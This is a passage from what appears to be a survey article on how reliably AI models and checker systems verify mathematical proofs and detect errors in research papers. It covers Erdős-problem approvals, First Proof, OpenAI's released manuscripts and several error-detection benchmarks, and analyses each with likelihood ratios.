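| Approved answers that mathematicians marked right or wrong | 200 |
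| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

The other 12 approved answers were ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended.

Therefore, 63 of 200 approvals from Aletheia's checker (31.5%) were correct. Feng and colleagues could measure this share directly, without estimating a base rate, because people read every answer the checker approved. Google DeepMind (2026) instead highlights the four open questions that Aletheia answered on its own. That count measures how well the system solves problems, and it would be the same if the checker had approved no other answers.

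The experts' verdicts were not always clear-cut. They accepted answers with small inaccuracies, and five of them disagreed about Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. Four thought it was correct, but the fifth rejected it because it justified an important deduction only by citing "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it. Such cases could change the 31.5% slightly, but at least 38 of the 137 rejected answers would have to be sound for more than half of the approvals to be right.

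### How a decent checker approves mostly wrong proofs

Nobody graded the 488 problems on which the checker approved nothing, so its pass and catch rates are unknown. The counts still limit how strong the evidence from an approval could have been. This calculation leaves out the 12 ambiguous answers and treats each of the other 688 problems as one argument. In the best case for the checker, all 488 arguments that it rejected were flawed. Its pass rate would then be 100%, and it would have accepted 137 of the 625 flawed arguments, or 22%. The likelihood ratio of an approval would be 1 / 0.22, or about 4.6. If the checker rejected any sound arguments, the ratio was lower.

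In that best case, 63 of the 688 problems (9%) had a sound answer, and an approval raised the chance of soundness from 9% to 31.5%. The checker was useful because it reduced the number of answers the mathematicians had to read from 700 to 212. But flawed answers outnumbered sound ones ten to one, so a checker that accepts about a fifth of the flawed answers will approve two of them for each sound one. With the ratio of 13.5 that GPT-5 reached on competition proofs, about 58% of approvals would have been right. Reaching 90% would require a ratio of about 89, so the checker could accept only one flawed answer in 89.

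Aletheia writes a new answer after each rejection, which gives its checker more chances to approve a flawed one. Suppose Aletheia can't solve a problem and writes five flawed answers, and the checker has an independent 95% chance of catching each. The chance that it catches all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so it would approve a flawed answer on about 23% of such problems, close to the 22% in the study. Aletheia's checker may therefore be better at judging a single proof than its record suggests, but users see only the answer it approves.

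### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Most of these misreadings came from terms with several accepted meanings. For example, "convolution", a way of combining two sequences, can use pairs of positions that add up to a given number or pairs that multiply to it. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia that explanation. A checker that misreads the problem in the same way as the writer will correctly find the proof valid and approve it.

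In other cases, the problem itself was misstated. A stronger version of Problem 75 on the site asks for a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs, that meets two conditions. First, colouring the points so that joined points always differ must take ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. Second, any n of the points must include at least some fixed fraction of n with no two joined. Aletheia described a graph where that fraction is a quarter. However, the intended problem also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and Aletheia's graph has more. The site had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out this condition.

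A formal proof would not have exposed this mistake, because an exact translation of the 1995 wording into Lean would have left out the same condition. Aletheia's answer also contained an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics.

Of the 200 approved proofs, 13 (6.5%) solved the intended problem. Nine of those 13 solutions were already in the literature, where Aletheia had found five of them. Feng and colleagues once counted nine solutions as new, but that number fell to four as they and other experts found earlier solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a later survey, gives an outdated count of five seemingly new solutions.

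### Errors that authors later corrected

Checkers also miss many errors in papers by human mathematicians. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* introduces ArxivMathGradingBench, a collection of 100 mathematics preprints from 2023 to 2025 with 109 known errors. To build it, the researchers checked by hand preprints whose authors had later posted a new version with a note about a faulty lemma or theorem. The errors vary in seriousness. One author had overlooked one of the two equations that define a set, and no longer knew whether the paper's main result was true. Another corrected a calculation in a lemma after a reader pointed out the mistake, and the main results stayed the same.

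In the researchers' method, *pseudo-formalisation*, a model rewrites a proof as a series of small modules in ordinary language. Each module contains its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. A model then checks the modules one at a time, assuming that the earlier results they use are correct. Finally, a model reviews the possible flaws found and decides which to report.

For example, one olympiad solution includes an early result that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the early result but has members with different signs. The rewritten proof puts the early result next to the argument that misuses it, so the checker can compare the two without keeping track of the whole solution.

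GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, carried out every stage of pseudo-formalisation and also read the same papers in the ordinary way. Pseudo-formalisation found more of the known errors and reported fewer problems that matched no known error. But even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Both also reported several unmatched problems per paper, so a report of no flaws in a whole paper would be rare. A reader might instead treat the lack of a complaint about a particular lemma as evidence that it is sound. If the checker misses 40% of faulty lemmas, the lack of a complaint multiplies the odds that the lemma is sound by at most 1 / 0.4, or 2.5.

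The improvement seems to come more from spelling out the assumptions than from reading the proof in small portions. On the competition proofs in Hard2Verify, the researchers also had the model judge one original step per call, with the full solution in view. This took about 56 calls per solution to catch as many wrong steps as one ordinary reading, although the model's objections were more often correct. A single reading of the rewritten proof did better than an ordinary reading.

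### The First Proof problems

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have met in their own research. The first batch, in February 2026, had ten problems and a one-week time limit. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians, while eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* credited OpenAI with solving half of the problems. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, later collected First Proof answers with settled expert verdicts, including three by OpenAI. Mathematicians agree that OpenAI's answers to problems 4 and 6 are correct and that its answer to problem 2 is flawed.

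For the second batch, four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three mathematicians refereed each one. The researchers who developed pseudo-formalisation turned these reports into another test. They dropped one system, whose proofs each had many errors, and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 proofs. The referees considered 3 of them essentially flawless and wanted major revisions to the other 13, which contained 24 separate errors. One of those 13 had to show that an operation reverses an ordering, but at the decisive point it asserted the reversal without proving it.

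This time the checker was GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort. It could search the web for definitions but could not visit the First Proof website. To get credit for an error, it had to locate it and explain what was wrong. An ordinary reading found 54% of the errors and pseudo-formalisation found 66%, a difference of about three errors. With both methods, roughly a quarter of the problems it flagged matched nothing the referees had reported. Repeating the ordinary reading found almost no more errors, while repeating the module checks in pseudo-formalisation raised the share of errors found to 71%.

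Both methods began by comparing the theorem in the proof with the assigned problem. This comparison could catch some of the misreadings that spoiled the Erdős answers, but it can't detect when the assigned problem is misstated.

### Proofs that rest on a false fact

Sun tested 21 proofs from the first batch, 11 valid and 10 invalid. When GPT-5.4 read each proof as a whole, it caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs in a typical run. The invalid proofs it missed presented false mathematical claims as established facts, within arguments that otherwise looked rigorous.

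In one of these proofs, Aletheia reached a contradiction by calculating the same quantity in two ways, getting 0 one way and either 1 or −1 the other. The 0 depended on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. For a space built from finitely many pieces, this number is the count of the pieces with alternating signs (corners minus edges plus faces, and so on). A second space that covers the first one twice has two copies of every piece, so its Euler characteristic is twice as large. The proof stated that this doubling rule always holds for a wider class of infinite spaces, which is false. The rest of the step follows correctly from the false rule, so a checker that doesn't know the rule's limits will find nothing wrong.

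Sun's step-by-step checker has to support such a rule before using it. For each step, it writes out the full reasoning and separates what the proof has already established from outside facts. Every outside fact needs a proof or a precise source, and the checker must confirm that the fact applies. If it can't find support, the step stays unresolved. The checker accepts a proof only when it has resolved every step, and rejects it after five consecutive attempts without progress. If it finds an apparent definite error, it checks again before rejecting the proof.

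The table shows averages over three runs. A rejection of an invalid proof counted only if the checker also identified a step that was wrong.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 8.2 |
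| Step-by-step checker | 8 | 10 | no misses |

The step-by-step checker requires support for every fact, so it caught every invalid proof but also rejected three valid ones that relied on conventions specialists leave unstated. Two of those proofs divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive in this setting. The simpler sentence-by-sentence method had the same overall score, 18 out of 21, and accepted only one invalid proof, the one with the false rule about the Euler characteristic.

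Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish a high catch rate. A checker that catches 75% of such proofs would catch all ten about 6% of the time, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. Running the test three times doesn't help much, because the proofs are the same each time. The results of the step-by-step and sentence-by-sentence checkers differ by only one invalid proof.

The proofs were also public, so models may have been exposed to discussions of them. Sun discarded any run whose logs showed direct exposure to First Proof material. As a further check, he gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a single prompt asking it to find any flaws or significant gaps, and it judged all 21 proofs correctly. He suspects that its training data included First Proof material, but the wording of the prompt may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

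### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to the repository's own description, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). The others have only prose proofs. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

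The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) follows *Scientific American* in crediting outside experts.

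Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. Experts had not yet had time to read most of the others, so this figure is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

Some manuscripts are hard to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about the company's release, and it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result, because checkers also reject sound proofs and the quoted remark doesn't identify a faulty step for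 an expert to examine.

### What the Lean files cover

A result with a Lean proof is much safer, provided that Lean checked the claim in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes an OpenAI manuscript that requires a two-dimensional complex, a space built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. If an omitted condition is an assumption, the formal theorem is more general than the written one, but if it is part of the conclusion, Lean has checked a weaker claim.

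A Lean file may also cover only part of a result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result, but warned that these labels don't show that the files compile. In two of the 19, the formal proofs the study inspected covered only part of the family's claims.

A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites a preprint arguing that parts of this proof don't match their Lean versions. If the preprint is right, experts still need to check the written argument for those parts.

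Mismatches are common even when people write the formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for discrepancies and confirmed the findings themselves. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. For another 7 papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

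The models reported nothing significant for the other 32 papers, and nobody had found a further mistranslation by the time the researchers published their account. That is a good result for model checkers, though the dataset had not been public for long. The task is also narrower than checking a proof, because the models only had to compare two versions of a statement and did not have to follow the argument for it. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of mistranslations by October 2026.

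## Published papers: errors in equations, in text and in conclusions

A single research paper may include equations, tables, descriptions of experiments and claims about what the results mean, so it can be used to test whether a checker handles mathematics better than other material. Comparing separate benchmarks is riskier, because a set of proofs and a set of other arguments usually differ in length, authorship and how well hidden the flaws are. Within one paper, at least the author and the surrounding text stay the same.

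### Formulas and prose in the same papers

Bianchi and colleagues made this comparison in December 2025 with their checker, which runs on GPT-5. The model first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. It then re-examines each one, removes apparent false alarms, and marks as "substantive" any mistake that could change a result or mislead a reader. Its instructions exclude matters of opinion, such as novelty and the choice of experiments.

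To measure how often the checker's reports were correct, the researchers took a random sample of 60 published AI papers in which it had reported at least one substantive mistake. They divided the papers among themselves and confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes, or 83.2%. This selection may have raised the figure. Only 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared, had a mistake that the checker classified as substantive. Authors who make one serious error may also make more small ones, which would make the checker's other reports on their papers correct more often.

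One confirmed report concerns a theorem that, under certain conditions, a neural network that processes graphs never gives two different graphs the same output. The checker flagged the proof for treating equal outputs as if they must come from the same points with the same values. The human reviewer then showed that the theorem is false by finding a counterexample. In it, one graph has two unconnected points with the values 0 and 2, and the other has two unconnected points with the values 1 and 3. The network's only layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The output pools the values from before and after the swap, which are 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs.

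False alarms typically came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF into text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker flagged a formula that was correct in the original.

The checker was less reliable at judging how serious a mistake was. The reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, and the checker had marked 62 of those 86 as substantive. Someone who read only the reports marked substantive would have missed the other 24.

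In the test with 90 planted errors, the checker found 60.0% on average over three runs. The table breaks this down by type. The numbers of errors for each type are inferred. If each percentage pools the three runs, only three ways of dividing the 90 errors fit the published figures. The last column gives the upper limit on the likelihood ratio when the checker reports nothing wrong with a particular item.

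| Type of error | Share found (%) | Errors planted (inferred) | Upper limit on likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula or other mathematics | 66.7 | 25 to 33 | 3.0 |
| Table or figure | 61.9 | 7 to 21 | 2.6 |
| Text | 55.9 | 31 to 37 | 2.3 |
| Cross-reference | 53.8 | 13 | 2.2 |

The checker seems best at mathematics, but there are too few errors to be sure. Assuming 29 formula errors and 34 text errors, the middle of the three possible splits, the 10.8-point gap between formulas and text has a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +35 points, so the checker could be better at text. Even if each run counted as a new set of errors, which would exaggerate the evidence, the interval would run from about −3 to +25 points. A test would need roughly 300 errors of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The gap between formulas and cross-references is larger,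 at 12.9 points, but even less certain because there were only 13 cross-reference errors.

The errors also varied in difficulty, from wrong citations and simple miscalculations to errors that required advanced mathematics. If the planted text errors were subtler than the formula errors, the checker would find fewer of them even if it were equally good at checking text and formulas.

Of the mistakes reported in the 2,500 published papers, 54% concerned mathematics and 31% concerned text. These percentages don't show whether the checker is better at noticing mathematical mistakes or the papers contain more of them.

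### From SPOT to Google's Paper Assistant Tool

SPOT, which Son and colleagues published in May 2025, is a benchmark of 91 author-acknowledged errors in papers from ten scientific fields. Of these errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated figures, and 18 are mismatches between text, tables and figures. The other nine concern statistics, materials or experimental set-up.

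On SPOT, OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the errors in an average run, and only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error. It did much better on mathematics, finding 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once in four attempts per paper, but it found none of the duplicated figures in those attempts. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures but fewer than 5% of the equation errors. SPOT therefore mainly compares mathematics with images and provides less evidence about prose.

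Experts examined the reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made on two withdrawn papers. One was a mathematics paper with a gap in the proofs of two theorems. Both models criticised only Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. The other paper was about making porous materials with an acid. o3 mistakenly reported a contradiction between the best acid concentration, given as 0.006–0.016 M, and the 0.2 M used in the experiments. The first was the concentration in the final mixture, and the second was the concentration before mixing. Gemini 2.5 Pro found one mistake that was missing from the SPOT benchmark, a wrong unit that made a surface area 10,000 times too small. SPOT can therefore count a correct report as a false alarm, though the experts found only this one case.

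In June 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* reported a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which contain 29 equation or proof errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and the Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

The tool divides a paper into segments by theme and gives the more complex ones more computation. Separate processes examine each segment with the whole paper as context, and a final step merges their reports and searches the web to remove invented papers and theorems. In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of maps, while the tool constructed a counterexample that revealed a fatal gap in the main theorem's proof.

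The Google paper lists SPOT's 21.1% beside these results as the earlier record. However, that score covers every type of error in SPOT, including the errors in figures that o3 never caught, and SPOT's grading was stricter, as the Google researchers acknowledge. On the 48 SPOT cases that can be solved without looking at figures, o3 found 34.6% of the errors in an average run. That is a fairer baseline for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2% and suggests real but smaller progress.

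The Google researchers did not count false alarms on these 26 papers, so the number of mistaken complaints that came with the 26 correct ones is unknown. They explain that if a model lists ten problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical error, someone may have to sift through about 100 complaints to find it.

Surveys of authors give a rough idea of how often the tool is wrong. Google offered an earlier version of it to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Among respondents, 55.8% of 124 STOC authors and 64.8% of 733 ICML authors described its feedback as mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Over 90% of both groups still found the feedback mostly or very helpful.

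If the tool reports no problem with an equation or proof, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − 0.897), or 9.7. For a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the limit is 2.2. The difference is large, but the tool's limit is based on only three misses. Its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%, which would put the limit between about 4 and 28.

### Withdrawn papers and the problem of reading the file

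In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested five models on 245 papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of a specific critical error. About half were mathematics papers, and most of the others were in physics or computer science. The researchers turned off web search so that the models couldn't find the authors' explanations online. Google's tool does search the web, and some explanations of the SPOT errors may have been in Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data, so both results on SPOT may be somewhat too high.

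Each model could report up to five problems per paper. A report counted as finding the error only if Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, in separate calls, both judged that it matched the authors' explanation. The same two models estimated the precision of the reports. The table gives results for papers supplied as PDFs.

| Checker | Problems reported per paper | Papers in which it found the stated error (%) | Estimated precision (%) |
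|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8 | 48.2 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 38.4 | 23.3 |
| o4-mini | 4.7 | 38.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 11.0 | 36.4 |

These precision estimates are far below the 83.2% of the GPT-5 checker's reports that people confirmed. That checker could report small slips, which are easier to confirm, while these models had to name the most critical problems. The estimates also depend heavily on which model judges the reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone would have accepted 55.0% of o3's reports, whereas o3 itself accepted 36.9%.

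The share of errors counted as found also depends on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, o3 would have found the stated error in 80.4% of papers. Gemini once matched a complaint about an unnumbered equation to an admitted error in equation 13, on the grounds that the two were "extremely likely" to be the same equation.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found no problem in 159 of the 245 papers (64.9%), although every paper had a critical error. Even if the model had accepted every sound paper, a no-flaw report would be about 1.5 times as likely for a sound paper as for a flawed one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.649).

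Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have reported no flaws in some papers only because it had trouble reading the PDFs. When Zhang and Abernethy gave it the LaTeX source, the marked-up text used to produce the PDF, it reported an average of 3.4 problems and found the stated error in 24.1% of papers. Using the source made little difference to o3, which found 50.6% of the stated errors that way.

### Planted errors that break a central claim

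Errors that lead to a withdrawal are serious, but researchers can study them only after authors admit them. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert 713 errors into papers accepted at ICML, each meant to invalidate one of a paper's main claims. They filtered out superficial changes. The tested models then had to rank the passages most likely to contain an error.

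GPT-5 did best, with the planted error among its top three passages in 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%. The corresponding figures were 12.6% and 21.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15.7% and 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-three results of the five models tested were within seven points of each other, so GPT-5's lead came mostly from the longer list. Someone using that list would have to check up to ten passages per paper and would still miss the planted error in 61% of papers.

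The checker that found 60% of the errors planted by Bianchi and colleagues also used GPT-5. Those errors included wrong cross-references and simple miscalculations, and the checker reviewed its findings in a second step. The difference shows how much a catch rate can depend on who plants the errors and how they define a hard one.

### Conclusions that don't follow from the results

A paper with correct equations and accurate tables can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether systems that write peer reviews notice such errors. They describe a paper's reasoning as a chain in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the findings the paper presents as its contribution. A reader can check the last two links using the paper alone.

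The researchers had a language model break these links in nearly 150 AI papers, in three ways:

- To alter a finding, it turned a correlation into a cause, reversed the direction of a causal claim, or removed a condition. For example, a speech system that "outperforms text-only baselines and prior speech LLM methods" became one that outperforms all existing models.
- To alter a conclusion, it added a result that no experiment supported. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, and the altered version also claimed a gain of 7%.
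- To alter a result, it weakened or negated the evidence and left a conclusion that depended on it. In one table, ChatGPT's consistency score fell from 0.907 to 0.807.

Dycke and Gurevych then compared automatic reviews of the altered and original papers. If the systems detected the broken reasoning, their reviews of the altered papers should on average contain more comments about soundness, fewer positive statements and lower scores. As a control, they also made harmless changes, such as switching between American and British spelling. The broken reasoning had no significant effect on the reviews.

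This measures an average, so the systems may still have noticed some flaws. A reviewer may also reasonably spend its space on a more serious weakness than one exaggerated sentence. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested detection more directly on 115 of the altered papers, by counting how often a review mentioned the planted error among the paper's weaknesses. The table gives percentages for five of the seven systems.

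| Reviewing system | Altered finding | Altered result | Altered conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24 | 29 | 27 | 27 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9 | 26 | 27 | 21 |
| TreeReview | 10 | 20 | 26 | 19 |
| AgentReview | 10 | 16 | 20 | 15 |
| DeepReview | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

ProReviewer is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to keep a log of the paper's claims, its own open questions and the evidence it has found. It uses the log to choose which section or table to read next. AI-Scientist-v2 used a model about 50 times as large and did just as well on altered conclusions and nearly as well on altered results. ProReviewer's lead comes mainly from altered findings, perhaps because the log prompts it to compare a claim in the introduction with experiments much later in the paper. The overall gap of six points could be due to chance, since the comparison covered only 115 papers.

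Even the best system's reviews omitted 73% of the planted errors, including some that the system had recorded in its log. If one of its reviews contains no criticism of a conclusion, the odds that the conclusion is sound rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − 0.27), or about 1.4.

The objections ProReviewer included were mostly well supported. Two people examined 120 points from its reviews and found that for 84.2% of them, the log supported the point and described the paper accurately. Most failures came from misread tables or from explanations that the paper never gave. A review could therefore contain many accurate observations and still miss the main flaw.

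### Contradictions in one sentence and across a paper

In the August audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR. Each error contradicted something else in the manuscript, and he checked that the contradicting evidence was still there, so finding the errors didn't require outside knowledge. When he asked for an ordinary review, the two models he tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of them.

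Detection rates varied widely by type of error. In one type, an inserted statistical result undermined the claim beside it, as in "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". Researchers usually call a result significant only if p is below 0.05, so the sentence contradicts itself. Working from text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of these errors and Qwen2.5-VL caught 28%. In another type, an altered number in the abstract or introduction disagreed with the results. Pixtral-Large caught 36% of those and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

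Both types of numerical error involve simple mathematics, but only the second requires the model to compare distant parts of the paper. The distance between conflicting passages may therefore matter as much as whether the error is mathematical. Fang, Feng and Gurevych also found that many of the errors ProReviewer missed were numerical inconsistencies. Two models are too few to confirm this explanation, and both are old open models that current systems would probably outperform.

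The models' overall scores were even less informative. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. Working from text alone, the two models gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised the scores and lowered the share of errors found. Half of the reviews the models wrote without figures described figures anyway.

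### "Clear errors" in nearly every article

The reviewing systems missed most planted flaws, but other models report flaws in almost every article. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (April 2026), Thelwall asked three open models whether articles contained "any clear errors in the design or application of its research methods", and told them to leave out any errors they were unsure about. The roughly 34,000 articles came from eight journals, covering subjects from chemistry and farming to the humanities.

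The next table combines the eight journals and leaves out replies without a clear yes or no. The last column shows the largest factor by which a "yes" could multiply the probability that an article has a clear error.

| Model | Articles said to have clear errors (%) | Range across journals (%) | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.9 | 97 to nearly 100 | 1.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 58 to 95 | 1.12 |
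| DeepSeek R1 70B | 79.7 | 58 to 86 | 1.25 |

The last column follows from simple counting. Let d be the share of articles that really have a clear error and f the share that the model flags. The articles that are both flawed and flagged can't outnumber the flawed ones, so

P(flawed, given a flag) ≤ d / f.

A flag can therefore multiply the probability of an error by at most 1 / f. Suppose 10% of the articles have a clear error. If Gemma 3 flags all of those, its flag raises the probability from 10% to 10.1%. If it flags sound and flawed articles equally often, the probability stays at 10%.

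Most of these articles may have clear errors, but even then a flag would provide almost no information about which ones do. If the true share were 95%, a flag from Gemma 3 could raise the probability that an article has a clear error to 96% at most. The answers also depended more on the model than on the journal. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 97% of articles in the journal *Humanities* and gpt-oss-120b in 58% of the same articles, so the two models must have disagreed about more than a third of them.

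Thelwall looked at the reported errors in 30 articles. Some reports were wrong, and others pointed to real but minor slips, such as a missing decimal point. He found two plausible cases of a more serious problem, but they were too complex for him to be sure.

The GPT-5 checker from December 2025 also reported a mistake in nearly every paper, yet people confirmed most of its reports. Knowing that it had flagged a paper was no more informative than Gemma 3's "yes". Its useful output was the individual reports, which gave a location and a reason that someone could check. When any checker flags nearly everything, the reader has to ignore the overall verdict and look at each objection.

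### Asking for a review or asking for errors

The prompt partly determines whether a model misses flaws or reports too many. Xi and colleagues describe an early experiment in which GPT-4 read 13 short papers with planted errors. It did poorly when asked to review the papers and better when asked to find errors. Because a review also has to cover novelty, clarity and importance, FLAWS asks only for passages that may contain errors.

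Alharbi tested the difference on a larger scale by adding an instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the claims about figures against the images. The share of planted errors that the models found rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. He measured only this share, so some of the gain may have come from the models listing more problems.

The share nearly doubled, but the models still miss most of the errors, so a review that doesn't object to a particular claim is weak evidence for it. The upper limit on the likelihood ratio rises only from 1.14 to 1.29.

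Thelwall's results show the opposite risk. The gpt-oss-120b model reported clear errors in 89% of his articles, but it had accepted most of the university-level proofs in VerifierBench, including most of the flawed ones. The model therefore isn't consistently strict or lenient, though it isn't clear whether the material or the wording caused the change, since both differed.

The wording of the prompts also complicates the comparison between equations and conclusions. Google's researchers asked a model for errors, and it found over half of the faulty equations and proofs in a single call. The tests of faulty conclusions asked for reviews, because journals and conferences are starting to use automatic ones, and the best system mentioned 27% of the errors. That system was also a much smaller model, and its test used planted errors rather than natural ones. Some of the gap may come from a real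 weakness in judging conclusions, but testing that fairly would require giving the same strong model both kinds of error in the same papers and asking the same question about each.

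## Medicine, law, science and code under one test

A fair comparison between fields requires the same models to answer much the same question about each. Recchia and colleagues' FindTheFlaws collection comes closer to this than the tests described so far. It covers medicine, science, mathematics, law, code and Lojban, a constructed language with very few speakers and a grammar designed to be unambiguous. The model being tested reads a question with a worked solution, judges whether the solution is correct, and describes any error. Another language model then decides whether that description matches the experts'.

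The first round of tests, in early 2025, included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 added o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which were released in April and May 2025. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher, so the results are more useful for comparing fields than for judging how well current models detect flaws.

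### How the test sets differ

| Set | What the checker judges | Where the flaws came from | Solutions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to medical exam questions | A model's own mistakes | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Step-by-step answers to graduate-level science questions | Experts wrote flawed versions | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Step-by-step answers in mathematics | A model wrote flawed versions | 190 of 190 |
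| Python650 | Programs, and arguments about whether they work | Planted bugs, and model-written arguments for and against each program | 1,266 of 1,296 |
| CELS Law | Sentences about US contract and evidence law | Four model-written solutions per question | 40 of 40 |
| CELS Surgery | Sentences about surgical cases | Four model-written solutions per question | 212 of 220 |
| CELS Lojban | Sentences about Lojban | Four model-written solutions per question | 120 of 192 |

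The last column shows how many solutions the researchers kept after removing those with unreliable questions or answers. Most of the solutions removed were in Lojban and in medicine, where the clinicians' answers often differed from the official ones. In the three CELS sets, where experts labelled every sentence, the researchers also left out sentences on which the experts had no majority view. That removed roughly a fifth of the sentences in law and surgery and a seventh of those in Lojban. ProcessBench also leaves out cases that divided its experts.

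### What an approval was worth in each field

Recchia and colleagues scored the verdicts with the ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of the pass rate and the share of accepted items that are sound. This score doesn't reveal the pass and catch rates separately, but it does set a minimum for the likelihood ratio of a no-flaw report. If a set has s sound and n flawed items, and the checker has a pass rate p and an F1 score of F (as a fraction), then

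likelihood ratio = (n / s) / (2/F − 1 − 1/p).

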